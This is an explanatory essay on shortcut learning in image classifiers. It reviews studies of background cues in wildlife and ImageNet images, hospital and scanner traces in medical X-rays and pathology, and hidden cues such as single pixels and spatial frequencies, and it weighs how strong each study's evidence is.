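The example of the cow on a beach comes from *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018), which shows three photographs of cows with the five most confident labels from ClarifAI, a commercial image-recognition service. The labels for an Alpine pasture included "cow" at 0.99. For one beach photograph, the labels included "water" and "beach" but no animal, and for another, the most specific animal label was "mammal". The three photographs illustrate the problem, but they don't provide an error rate or show which network the service used or how its makers had trained it.

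The experiment in the paper concerns wild animals and does measure errors. Camera traps are fixed cameras that take pictures when something warm or moving passes, so the background at each site stays nearly the same and no photographer chooses the shot. Beery and colleagues used 57,868 images from 20 sites in the American Southwest, with 15 classes such as bobcat and coyote. They trained Inception-v3, a convolutional network that had already learned from ImageNet, on images from ten sites. They then tested it on pictures from other days at those ten sites and on pictures from nine new ones. These are its errors once they had removed the empty images:

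| | Sites seen in training | New sites |
|---|---|---|
| Whole images | 19.1% | 41.0% |
| Images cropped to the animal | 8.1% | 19.6% |

The network's error more than doubled at new sites. A background shortcut could produce this result, because each site had its own mixture of species, and a network that recognised a particular hillside could predict which animal was likely to be there. This would help at the familiar sites but be useless or misleading elsewhere. The researchers doubt that a change in how common the animals were explains the gap, because the overall mixture of species was similar across the old and new sites.

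Cropping the images tests how much the background contributes to the gap, but the result depends on how the gap is measured. The difference in error between old and new sites shrank from 22 to 11 percentage points, while the ratio of error at new sites to error at old ones rose from 2.2 to 2.4. Cropping also enlarges the animal, which makes the task easier everywhere, and a rectangular crop still includes some ground and bushes. New sites also differ in camera type, lighting and viewing angle, any of which could change how the animal itself looks. The study clearly shows that the network generalised badly to new sites, but the evidence that this was because it relied on the background is weaker.

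Classifying wildlife in new places was still a research problem in 2026, when *WildIng* combined these images with photographs from the African savanna to study shifts between whole regions.

### Swapping backgrounds

To isolate the effect of the background, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) changed it while leaving the object alone in *Noise or Signal*. They used ImageNet-9, a set of ImageNet photographs in nine broad classes such as dog, bird, insect and vehicle. They cut the objects out and pasted them onto backgrounds from other photographs, some from the same class and others from a class chosen at random.

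Pasting leaves rough edges and traces of the old background, so the researchers compared the two sets of pasted images with each other, not with the originals. The difference in accuracy between them is the background gap:

$$\text{background gap} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{same class}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{random class}}.$$

The table gives results for two ResNet-50 models, one trained on all of ImageNet and the other only on ImageNet photographs in the nine classes.

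| Test images | Trained on all of ImageNet | Trained on the nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Object on a background from its own class | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| Object on a background from a random class | 76.3% | 75.6% |
| Background alone | 17.8% | 43.6% |
| Background gap | 6.0 points | 14.3 points |

The control was necessary because pasting lowered the second network's score by more than six points even when the new background suited the object. A direct comparison with the originals would have made that loss look like an effect of the background.

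Both networks were also almost equally accurate when the background was random. The network trained on all of ImageNet had the smaller gap because it gained less accuracy from a suitable background. The last two rows suggest that it relies less on backgrounds, but this would not help a user who cares only about photographs with misleading backgrounds.

Xiao and colleagues tested two explanations for why full ImageNet training reduces the gap. The first was that ImageNet's finer classes force a network to examine the object, since two breeds of dog may appear on the same lawn. They trained networks on the same photographs divided into anywhere from 9 to 144 classes, and the finest division reduced the gap by only 2.3 points, to 13.3. The second was the amount of data. Increasing the number of training images sixteenfold raised accuracy but left the gap almost unchanged. Neither factor accounts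 for most of the reduction, and the researchers call its cause an open question.

Training on images with random backgrounds had a much larger effect. A network trained this way was 17.3 points more accurate on random backgrounds than one trained on the originals, and 22.3 points more accurate when every background came from a single wrong class. Its accuracy on background-only images fell to about 15%, close to the 11% expected from guessing. It also did worse on the original photographs, where backgrounds help predict the class.

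In the same study, networks trained only on backgrounds could classify 40 to 50% of test images, but some of this came from the size of the hole where the object had been. A network trained only on objects against black scored about 23% on the background-only images, apparently because it had learned which sizes go with which classes. The study also tested objects on many different backgrounds, and the network named the background's class for 87.5% of objects when each was paired with its most damaging background. Even the most damaging insect background fooled a ResNet-50 on only 52% of the objects that were not insects, and most others fooled it far less often.

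More accurate ImageNet models tended to have smaller gaps, but they also classified background-only images better. A model can get better at using backgrounds and still be misled by them less often if its recognition of objects improves faster.

### Waterbirds

To test remedies for shortcuts, researchers need a dataset in which they know the cue and its strength. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the most familiar such dataset by cutting birds out of one collection of photographs and pasting them onto scenes from another. The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, from all other birds, which count as landbirds. The water scenes show oceans or lakes, and the land scenes show bamboo or broadleaf forest.

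In the training set, 95% of each kind of bird appears on the matching background. *ExMap* (2024) lists the number of images in the four groups:

| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

The background alone is enough to classify 4,555 of these 4,795 images correctly. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on land and on water, so that even the combinations that are rare in training have enough images to measure accuracy. Sagawa and colleagues compute average accuracy by weighting each group's accuracy by the group's share of the training set, which approximates an i.i.d. test. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy among the four groups.

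They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet in the ordinary way, by minimising the average loss. It classified every training image correctly, but on the test set its average accuracy was 97.3% and its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%. *An Empirical Study on Distribution Shift Robustness* (2022) reports similar figures for ordinary training, 97.0% and 63.7%. Waterbirds on land are 1.2% of the training set, so a 40% error rate on them would lower the average by half a point.

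The result is too good for a network that used only the background, which would score 0% on the worst group. But after one pass through the training images, the network was close to using only the background, scoring 93.8% on average and 6.7% on the worst group. It apparently learned the background first and the birds later. Since it eventually fitted all 240 exceptions in the training set but still failed on many new ones, it probably memorised some of them instead of learning what a waterbird looks like.

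Sagawa and colleagues also tested group DRO, a method that minimises the loss on whichever group currently has the highest. After one pass through the data, it reached 86.0% on the worst group and 93.2% on average. The method requires someone to label the background of every training image. The same network could therefore learn to recognise most of the birds in every group from the same 4,795 images, so the low score under ordinary training is not just due to the rare birds being hard to recognise.

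Class imbalance may also explain part of the gap. Landbirds outnumber waterbirds by more than three to one, which can bias a network toward predicting "landbird" in ambiguous cases. Waterbirds on land may therefore be misclassified because of this bias as well as the forest behind them. The planted cue is also unusually simple, with two kinds of background and one fixed level of reliability. Later studies, including *Just Train Twice* (2021), used the same images and splits, so their results are easy to compare but all apply to one cue at one strength. Other experiments vary the reliability, size or colour of the backgrounds, or the size of the network.

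### Backgrounds in newer image models

Most recent tests include models that are not convolutional networks. *Seeing Beyond the Scene* (2025) tested CLIP and SigLIP2, two models trained to match images with text, on videos in which a person performing one action appears against the background of a different action. The models saw only the middle frame of each video and chose among 400 actions. CLIP named the person's action in 4.3% of cases and the background's in 15.1%, and SigLIP2's results were similar. The bias was strongest where the background was distinctive and usually accompanied one action. When the background came from a weather forecast, 89% of the answers were "presenting weather forecast". The test is severe, since a single frame may show little of a movement but the whole background.

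*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) describes how backgrounds affect the decisions of models such as CLIP and SigLIP 2. These models turn each image into a list of numbers that is roughly the sum of one part for the object and another for the background. The paper uses this property to train the models on synthetic images so that the background part matters less.

Diffusion classifiers, which adapt image generators to recognition, seem especially vulnerable. They try to reconstruct an image under each candidate label and choose the label with the smallest error. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026) found them strongly sensitive to changes in background and attributed this to the scoring rule, which sums the error over all pixels, so a large background can outweigh a small object.

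In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) asked chatbots that accept images to count parts of familiar things that had been altered, such as the stripes on an Adidas logo with a fourth stripe added. The models counted correctly 17% of the time on average, and removing the background raised their accuracy by 21 points. The background seems to have led them to give the usual number instead of counting. Counting is a different task from recognising an object, but the background acts as a cue in a similar way.

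*How Far Is Too Far?* (Bersch, Tran and Roig, 2026) is the most direct successor to the ImageNet-9 experiments. It covers 35 models, including convolutional networks such as ResNet-50 and EfficientNet as well as transformers and CLIP. Earlier tests mostly compared matching backgrounds with mismatched ones, whereas Bersch and colleagues varied the degree of mismatch. They removed the objects from 1,137 ImageNet photographs, filled in the holes and pasted in other objects that varied in how closely they were related to the originals.

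To measure how closely two classes are related, they used the last layer of trained classifiers, which holds a list of weights for each class. If $u_i$ and $u_j$ are the lists for two classes, the distance between them is

$$D_{ij} = 1 - \frac{u_i \cdot u_j}{\|u_i\|\,\|u_j\|},$$

which is 0 when the lists point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. The researchers rescaled these distances and averaged them over ten classifiers. By this measure a hen is close to other birds, so a hen pasted into a scene that originally contained another bird counts as a small mismatch.

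Accuracy declined steadily as the distance grew, falling by 9 to 19 points, depending on the model, between the closest pairings and the most distant. The decline held for all 35 models after the researchers accounted for the object's size and position and for differences between individual objects and backgrounds. Six representative models also named the missing object from the filled-in background alone in 13.3% of cases on average, compared with 0.1% expected from guessing among 1,000 classes.

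This comes closer than the older studies to measuring how much a background matters, but the curve depends on how distance is measured. Distances from several other image classifiers gave the same decline, while distances based on word meanings or on a dictionary-like concept hierarchy gave curves of different shapes. The curve also depends on the scene. Most backgrounds, especially natural landscapes, reduced accuracy more when they were less related to the object, but for a minority, more often scenes of human life, accuracy rose with distance. Bersch and colleagues suggest that natural scenes look more alike and so create stronger expectations, but they did not test this explanation.

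## Medical images: hospitals, scanners and skin markings

X-rays carry traces of the hospital that took them, because hospitals use different scanners, position patients differently and process the images in their own ways. Some hospitals also treat far more cases of a disease than others, so the hospital can predict the diagnosis, much as a wildlife camera's site can predict the animal. A network may therefore rely on traces of the hospital instead of the core feature, which is the effect of the disease on the body.

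### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) tested convolutional networks on images from the hospitals that supplied their training data and on images from other hospitals. They collected 158,323 frontal chest X-rays: 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital and 3,807 from a network run by Indiana University. According to labels derived from radiologists' written reports, 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% at Indiana.

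Accuracy is a poor measure for diseases this rare, since a network that never diagnosed pneumonia would be right about 99% of the time at the NIH. Medical studies usually report the area under the ROC curve (AUC) instead. A network gives each X-ray a score, and X-rays that score above a chosen threshold count as pneumonia. Lowering the threshold catches more cases but also causes more false alarms. The ROC curve plots the share of pneumonia cases caught against the share of patients without pneumonia who are wrongly flagged, as the threshold changes. The area under it equals the probability that a random patient with pneumonia scores higher than a random patient without it, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

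The researchers trained three copies of DenseNet-121, a 121-layer convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet. They used the Indiana images only for testing. These are the AUCs on images held out from training:

| Trained on | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai together | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

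The first two networks did significantly worse at each other's hospital than at their own, but neither did significantly worse at Indiana. The third network's score fell from 0.931 at its training hospitals to 0.815 at Indiana. With the threshold set to catch at least 95% of pneumonia cases, it raised a false alarm for 29% of the images without pneumonia from its training hospitals and for 77% of those from Indiana.

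The bottom row is also odd, because the network trained on both sources scored 0.931 on the two hospitals together but only 0.733 and 0.805 on them separately.

### Why knowing the hospital helps

Suppose two hospitals contribute 1,000 X-rays each. The pneumonia rate is 30% at hospital A and 1% at hospital B, so A has 300 cases and 700 other patients, and B has 10 cases and 990 others. Someone ranks every patient from A above every patient from B without looking at any X-rays.

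Now draw one patient with pneumonia and one without. The first comes from A and the second from B with a probability of 0.567, and the ranking is then correct. Both come from the same hospital with a probability of 0.420, which is a tie. Only in the remaining 1.3% of draws is the ranking wrong. So

$$\text{AUC} = \underbrace{\frac{300}{310}\cdot\frac{990}{1690}}_{0.567} + \frac{1}{2}\Bigg(\underbrace{\frac{300}{310}\cdot\frac{700}{1690}+\frac{10}{310}\cdot\frac{990}{1690}}_{0.420}\Bigg) \approx 0.78.$$

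This is better than the NIH network managed on its own hospital's patients by examining their lungs.

Zech and colleagues applied the same rule to their test images, ranking each one only by its hospital's pneumonia rate, and got an AUC of 0.861. This is higher than 0.78 mainly because most of the images came from the NIH, where pneumonia was rare.

Counting pairs in the same way also explains the odd row in the table. In nearly three quarters of all pairs, the patient with pneumonia comes from Mount Sinai and the one without it comes from the NIH. For the AUC to reach 0.931, the network must have ranked at least about 98% of these pairs correctly. It ranked only 80.5% correctly when both patients came from Mount Sinai and 73.3% when both came from the NIH. Mount Sinai's patients may have been more visibly ill, but that alone seems unlikely to explain why the cross-hospital pairs were so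 easy.

The network that apparently used the hospital cue also had the highest score at Indiana, perhaps because it was trained on the most images. Much of its drop from 0.931 to 0.815 therefore reflects an inflated score on images from the hospitals it was trained on. It would still have been the best of the three networks for a hospital in Indiana to use, although that ranking is based on only 39 cases of pneumonia.

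### Changing the pneumonia rates

To test whether the difference in rates was responsible, Zech and colleagues assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, each half from the NIH and half from Mount Sinai. In every set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, with equal rates for men and women. The sets differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals. The third column below gives the result of the previous section's calculation for each set.

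| Pneumonia rate at NIH | Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | AUC from hospital alone | Network's AUC at the two hospitals | Network's AUC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia, the better the networks did at the two training hospitals, regardless of which one had more cases. When the two hospitals had equal pneumonia rates, the networks scored almost the same there as they did elsewhere. The design is unusually good for medical imaging because the researchers controlled how strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia and tested more than two levels.

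The decline at Indiana is less certain than the rise at home. It is based on the same 39 cases, and the 95% confidence intervals are wide (0.645 to 0.819 for the balanced set and 0.552 to 0.730 for the last one). The reported significance tests compare each network's score at home with its score at Indiana, so they don't show that the unbalanced networks did worse at Indiana than the balanced one.

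The network relied on the hospital more as the hospital became more predictive, though the experiment's designers wanted it not to use the hospital at all. This doesn't demonstrate a shortcut bias, because an ideal statistician with the same images would also use the hospital, and would use it more as the rates diverged.

### Traces of the hospital

A network can use the hospital as a shortcut only if it can tell which hospital an image came from. Zech and colleagues trained another network to do this, and it correctly identified the hospital for 99.95% of the NIH's test images, 99.98% of Mount Sinai's and 95.6% of Indiana's. One clue was the laterality marker, a metal token that technicians place at the edge of the picture to mark the patient's left or right side. Its appearance often differed between hospitals.

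The network could apparently identify the hospital without the token. When the researchers divided NIH images into a grid of 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. That number may exaggerate how widely traces of the hospital are spread across the image, because units in the last layers have large receptive fields, so the response for one region can reflect a token in another.

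Training and using a network at a single hospital does not prevent shortcuts, because images can carry equally clear traces of the department where they were taken. At Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable X-rays taken on inpatient wards from those taken in the emergency department with no errors in 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%), so recognising the department could help a network predict it. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency images with inverted colours, so that air looked white. The researchers noticed this only when they inspected the images by hand.

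Even if a network can be trained to name the hospital, a pneumonia network may not use that information, just as a network that can report an object's position need not use position to recognise it. The experiment with the rates shows that the pneumonia network does use the hospital, but it can't identify which trace of the hospital is responsible, because the token, the scanner, the image processing and the patients all change together from one hospital to the next. Mount Sinai's patients were 63 years old on average and the NIH's were 47. Most of Mount Sinai's images were portable scans of inpatients too unstable to go to the radiology department, while all of Indiana's patients were outpatients.

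The pneumonia rates also depend partly on how the images were labelled. Mount Sinai's software counted an image as positive when the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than the other two used. A network could therefore score lower at a new hospital because a cue it relied on is missing, because the disease is milder and harder to see there, or because "pneumonia" is defined slightly differently. Isolating the scanner's effect would require X-raying the same patients on several machines, which is hard to justify because each image exposes them to radiation.

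### COVID-19 from two sources

In 2020 many groups trained networks to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays, often taking all their positive images from one collection and all their negative ones from another. In those datasets, an image's source alone predicted its label perfectly (an AUC of 1), so no sign in the lungs could have been a better cue.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a system to see what it had learned. They again used DenseNet-121. Their positive images were 408 X-rays that volunteers and researchers had gathered from scientific papers and websites, and their negative images were the 112,120 X-rays in the NIH collection. The networks did well on new images from these two sources but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain's Valencia region.

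The group then trained networks on the Spanish images, and these networks also did well on their own data and poorly on the other set. The Spanish data combined two collections from different periods, one from a single hospital and one from several. They still looked like a fairer test, because the positive and negative X-rays came from the same region and the same research team had published them.

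DeGrave and colleagues checked some other possible explanations for the gap. Large networks might be especially prone to learning accidental cues, but AlexNet and a logistic regression on fixed features showed the same gap. The two datasets might also define the disease differently, since X-rays in scientific papers probably show clear signs of it, whereas the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests. Counting a Spanish image as positive only when a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 did not close the gap.

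Heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they often highlighted the laterality markers, the edges of the image, the diaphragm or the outline of the heart. Because heatmaps alone are weak evidence, the group edited the X-rays. They swapped the markers between one positive and one negative image, and compared the effect with swapping 1,000 random patches of the same size. The network's estimated odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the negative image and fell to about 1/280 for the positive one. Most random swaps had far smaller effects. Moving the shoulders in a negative image up to the top corners, where they tended to be in positive images, also raised the odds sharply.

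The random patches are a fair control. However, the published figures come from single examples, so they show that a marker can change the network's estimate enormously, but not how many of its ordinary decisions depended on a marker.

The group also trained generative networks to alter negative X-rays until they resembled positive ones, and the reverse. The networks changed the markers and borders, but they also changed the opacity of the lungs, which is a real sign of the disease. The University of Washington's Allen School (2021), where the group works, announced the journal version of the study by saying that the models relied on shortcuts "rather than learning genuine medical pathology". This overstates the evidence, because DeGrave and colleagues conclude that a minority of the performance came from genuine signs.

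They say "minority" because half the performance disappeared at the new hospitals and some of the remaining half probably came from shortcuts as well. At both old and new hospitals, networks could recognise a patient's sex and whether the X-rays had passed through the body from front to back or back to front. If either is linked to COVID-19 in both places, a network can use it and still pass a test on outside data. The reasoning is sound, but the group did not measure how much of the remaining performance came from such cues, so their estimate of "a minority" has no lower limit.

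In an interview for Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, Janizek said that a better architecture had little effect, whereas better data had "a very sizable impact". Later work on the datasets fits this. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) used networks that each test for one suspected cue, such as image sharpness. If such a network can separate positive from negative X-rays, the dataset contains that shortcut. The method found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an open collection assembled by computer scientists. It found neither in three collections curated by medical professionals, though these could still contain shortcuts that were not tested for.

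Hiding part of the image is a broader check. A network that can still diagnose a disease with the relevant organ covered must be using something else. *Mask of Truth* (2025) found strong evidence of shortcuts in chest X-rays this way. In photographs of the back of the eye, the performance of glaucoma networks showed no sign of a shortcut, but the researchers warn that one could still be present. A network can look at the right part of the eye and use the wrong feature of it, and neither masking nor a heatmap would reveal that.

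### Treatment and ink

Some misleading cues come from treatment given after a diagnosis. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, and many of the X-rays labelled as collapsed lung in the NIH's collection show one. Zech and colleagues point out that a network could learn to detect the tube, which is easier to see than the collapse. The network might also do well at other hospitals, since they use chest tubes too. But it would miss untreated patients in an emergency department, who most need a diagnosis. *RoentMod* (2026) also lists medical devices, age, sex and body size among the established sources of shortcuts in chest X-rays.

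Ink can also act as a shortcut in photographs of skin. Doctors may outline a suspicious spot before they remove it, so a pen mark can predict melanoma. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* cites a test of a network that distinguished melanomas from harmless moles. The network reclassified several harmless moles as melanomas when there was ink beside them, and its specificity, the share of harmless moles it correctly cleared, dropped significantly. A ruler in the picture could mislead a network in the same way if doctors measure worrying spots more often than harmless ones.

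The researchers who cite this result kept photographs with pen marks in their own data. Their network had to tell invasive melanomas from those still confined to the top layer of the skin. Every spot in the collection needed surgery, so ink was a much weaker clue to the type of melanoma, though they concede that doctors might outline thicker melanomas more often. Pen marks can be anything from a strong shortcut to almost useless, depending on which patients a dataset includes.

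### Beer and refried beans

In all these cases the disease also leaves real signs in the image, so it is hard to tell how much of a network's success is due to the shortcut. Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) avoided this problem by choosing a task with no plausible core feature. They trained ResNet18 networks to predict from knee X-rays whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. The AUC was 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans.

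The images came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a large American study of knee disease, and numbered more than 25,000 according to Medical Economics (2024). If nothing about a person's taste for beans is visible in the knee, any score above 0.5 comes from other cues that accompany the habit. That assumption is probably safe for beans but a little less safe for beer, since drinking can affect body weight, and weight can affect knees.

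Ocean State Media's *Dartmouth study shows AI could be double-edged sword in medical research* lists race, gender, the city and the scanner model as likely cues. In related work on the same collection, *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis*, Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024) found that a ResNet18 could predict which clinic had taken an X-ray. People in different cities eat different things, so a network that can tell the clinics apart can do better than chance at predicting diet.

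Hill and colleagues also tried to eliminate the cues, but report that preprocessing the images could not simply remove or correct them. Dartmouth Health, the hospital group where the research took place, describes these attempts as "only marginally successful" in *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*. When the researchers prevented a network from using one cue, it learned another that it had previously ignored. Hill adds that a network could even learn the year an X-ray was taken.

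This is to be expected if the cues overlap. The scanner's model reveals the clinic, the clinic reveals the city, and the patient's background is linked to all of them, so hiding one cue leaves much of the same information available from the others. A small loss of accuracy after removing one cue is therefore poor evidence that the network did not rely on it. An audit before training, such as G-AUDIT's ranking of risky attributes in a dataset, can at least identify several candidate cues at once.

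The result weakens an argument that had become common in medical imaging, that a network's success at predicting an attribute proves the attribute is visible in the body. Hill and his co-authors want a higher standard of evidence for such claims. The AUCs are modest, however, and indicate the size of the shortcut only in these two tasks, so they would not transfer to another disease or dataset.

### Tumours and their grade

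Models can also use the hospital as a cue in microscope images of tumours. UChicago Medicine's *Artificial intelligence models to analyze cancer images can take shortcuts* describes models that easily identified which institution had submitted a tissue sample and used this to predict how the patient would fare. A model may also use one property of a tumour to predict another, because many of these properties occur together.

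A 2026 study examined this second problem in more than 8,000 patient samples of breast, colorectal, lung and endometrial cancer. The models predicted biomarkers, such as a mutation in a particular gene, from images of the tissue. University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology* gives the example of BRAF, a gene whose mutations often accompany microsatellite instability, a build-up of errors in repetitive stretches of DNA. A model can learn to recognise the instability and predict the mutation from it, but the prediction is then wrong for tumours that have only one of the two.

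To detect this, Dawood, Branson, Tejpar and their colleagues stratified the test, measuring accuracy separately within groups of similar patients. If every tumour in a group has the instability, recognising it no longer helps to predict the mutation. Accuracy fell substantially within such groups, and also when the test was limited to high-grade breast cancers. The researchers write that accuracy varies with the status of these linked biomarkers and other clinical variables.

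Performance would probably fall somewhat even for a model that recognised the mutation directly. High-grade tumours resemble each other more than they resemble low-grade ones, so testing only on them removes the easiest comparisons. The shortcut's share of the fall depends on how well a model without it would have done in the same groups.

The comparison with tumour grade is easier to interpret. Pathologists already grade tumours by how abnormal the tissue looks under the microscope. For certain biomarkers, grade alone was about 75% accurate, and the deep-learning systems were just over 80% accurate. So the systems added at most about five percentage points to what a pathologist's grade already provides. An accuracy of 80% is therefore weak evidence by itself that a model has detected a mutation, though the comparison doesn't prove that the systems used grade, since two methods can reach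 similar accuracy in different ways.

The university describes the systems only as leading machine-learning approaches, and pathology models often combine several kinds of network, so the study is evidence about deep learning for tissue images in general, not convolutional networks specifically. Its cue, microsatellite instability, is a real property of the tumour, unlike a scanner's trace, and would remain a useful predictor of BRAF mutations in any hospital where the two occur together. But for a patient whose tumour has one without the other, the prediction could lead to the wrong drug, so Dawood and colleagues would allow such models for triage but not in place of a molecular test.

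## Cues that people do not notice: single pixels, frequencies and camera traces

Besides visible cues such as snow, a pen mark or a hospital's metal token, networks use cues that hardly anyone would find by looking, such as one altered pixel, a small set of spatial frequencies or the camera's settings.

### A single pixel

Malhotra, Evans and Bowers (2020), in *Hiding a plane with a pixel*, added cues to CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes such as aeroplane, dog and ship. They enlarged each photograph from 32 by 32 pixels to 224 by 224 and changed one of its 50,176 pixels. Each class had its own average position and colour for this pixel, and individual images varied a little around that average.

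In two other versions of the dataset, the cue was a pattern of noise. One pattern turned 3% to 6% of the pixels black or white, and the percentage depended on the class. The other made the whole image lighter or darker by a class-specific amount, up to 50 on a scale of 0 to 255, and added slight random variation to each pixel.

The group trained VGG-16 and ResNet-101, two convolutional networks pretrained on ImageNet. Both classified test images almost perfectly when each image carried the cue for its own class. Without any cue, their accuracy fell nearly to chance (10%). When images carried the pixel or the black and white specks of a different class, accuracy was at or below chance, because the networks tended to predict the class that the cue belonged to. ResNet-101 did somewhat better than VGG-16 without the pixel, so it probably made some use of the rest of the image.

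In an earlier version of the experiment, the pixel had exactly the same position and colour in every image of a class. Malhotra and Bowers (2019), in *The contrasting roles of shape in human vision and convolutional neural networks*, report that swapping the pixels between classes reduced accuracy from nearly 100% to zero. They also tested whether learning about shape elsewhere would protect a network:

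- They added a pixel to only three of the ten classes. VGG-16 reached nearly 90% on the seven unaltered classes, so it was learning to recognise objects, but it still relied entirely on the pixel for the other three.
- They trained VGG-16 on the unaltered photographs first and added the pixels afterwards. The network switched to the pixels and lost what it had learned. Without them, it was again close to chance.

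These extreme results are weak evidence of a bias towards shortcuts, because the fixed pixel predicted the class perfectly, while the objects themselves allowed an accuracy of about 90%. An ideal statistician would also have relied on the pixel. The experiments were meant to test whether these networks have a built-in preference for shape strong enough to override a better predictor, and they showed that the networks do not.

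A network may also find the pixel more easily than expected. Enlarging a small photograph makes it smooth, so an isolated dot may be its sharpest feature, and a small filter can respond to little except the dot. This can't be the whole explanation, because Malhotra and colleagues found much the same pattern in photographs at their original size.

Changing the training algorithm or adding common forms of regularisation, which discourage a network from fitting its training data too closely, made no qualitative difference. But when the group replaced the network's first layer with fixed Gabor filters, the network relied far less on the planted cues, though its overall performance fell. These filters respond to stripes and edges of a given width and direction, much like cells in the early visual cortex. Researchers were still using the coloured pixel in 2026 to try to forecast when networks would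 fail.

People might ignore such a pixel only because they can't see it, so *Feature blindness* (Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers, 2022) used unfamiliar objects whose features were easy to see and predicted the category to different degrees. People often ignored highly predictive features and went by overall shape or colour, even when these predicted the category less well. When neither shape nor colour was useful, they failed to learn the task. Convolutional networks used the most predictive feature, even after training that gave them a preference for shape. Malhotra and his co-authors conclude that the statistics of the data drive learning in the networks, while existing biases strongly constrain learning in people.

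### Spatial frequency

Imagine a grey card whose brightness rises and falls smoothly from left to right. If it goes from light to dark and back once, it has a spatial frequency of one cycle per image. If it does so fifty times, the card has fifty narrow dark stripes and a frequency of fifty. On a card $N$ pixels wide, the brightness at position $x$ might be

$$b(x) = 128 + 100\cos\left(\frac{2\pi u x}{N}\right),$$

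where $u$ is the number of cycles.

Any image is a sum of waves like this, with different directions and frequencies. A Fourier transform computes how much of each wave the image contains. Researchers can filter the image by setting some of these amounts to zero and adding the remaining waves together.

In a photograph of a zebra, the gradual change from bright sky to dark ground is mostly low frequency. The stripes have higher frequencies, and the individual hairs higher still. Blurring the photograph removes the high frequencies and leaves the shading and rough outlines. But shape and texture do not correspond exactly to low and high frequencies, because a crisp outline combines many frequencies and a single bright dot contains every frequency in equal amounts.

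Jo and Bengio used this kind of filtering in *Measuring the Tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities* (2017). They made two filtered versions each of CIFAR-10 and a collection of house-number photographs, one with only the low frequencies kept and the other with a random selection of frequencies removed. They chose the filters so that people could still recognise what the pictures showed. Convolutional networks trained on one version often did much worse on another, with gaps of up to 28%, and making the networks much deeper barely helped.

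The networks had evidently learned something that the filters changed and that people don't need. But the result doesn't show which frequencies a network relied on. A filter also leaves faint ripples that are absent from ordinary photographs, so some of the loss in accuracy may come from the unfamiliar look of the images.

### Dominant frequencies

Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, in *What do neural networks learn in image classification?* (2023), tested which frequencies networks rely on to recognize each class. They trained networks on ten ImageNet classes, then removed one frequency at a time from the images of a class and measured how much the loss increased. They defined the class's dominant frequencies as the 5% whose removal increased the loss most.

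They then removed the other 95% from every test image and measured how often the network still recognised the class and how often it wrongly gave that label to images of the other nine classes. If this false alarm rate is also high, the remaining frequencies bias the network towards the class whatever the image shows. The table gives both rates for four classes, with false alarms in brackets. All the networks in it are convolutional.

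| Network and training | Zebra | Container ship | Siamese cat | Airliner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 80% (12%) | 54% (19%) | 80% (4%) | 8% (0%) |
| ResNet18, AutoAugment | 26% (1%) | 18% (6%) | 22% (1%) | 0% (0%) |
| ResNet18, AugMix | 16% (1%) | 88% (24%) | 34% (3%) | 8% (1%) |
| ResNet18, stylised images | 6% (0%) | 6% (6%) | 98% (55%) | 46% (13%) |
| ResNet50 | 16% (5%) | 70% (23%) | 42% (4%) | 54% (22%) |
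| VGG16 | 6% (5%) | 70% (42%) | 66% (4%) | 18% (1%) |

The plain ResNet18 recognised 96% of zebras in unfiltered images, so it kept most of its accuracy on them with only a twentieth of the frequencies. Its accuracy on wagons fell from 80% to zero. AutoAugment and AugMix, which alter the training images automatically, weakened some of these dependencies, but AugMix strengthened the one for container ships. Training on stylised images, which had raised shape-bias scores in the texture experiments, nearly eliminated the dependency for zebras but produced a much stronger one for Siamese cats. Wang and colleagues describe the cat shortcut as based on shape.

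The 98% result for Siamese cats is less impressive than it looks, because the same network also classified more than half of the other filtered images as Siamese cats. The frequencies may carry a cat-like cue, or the network may default to that class when images are this strange. The test also shows only that a few frequencies are enough for recognition, and a network may use many others when they are available.

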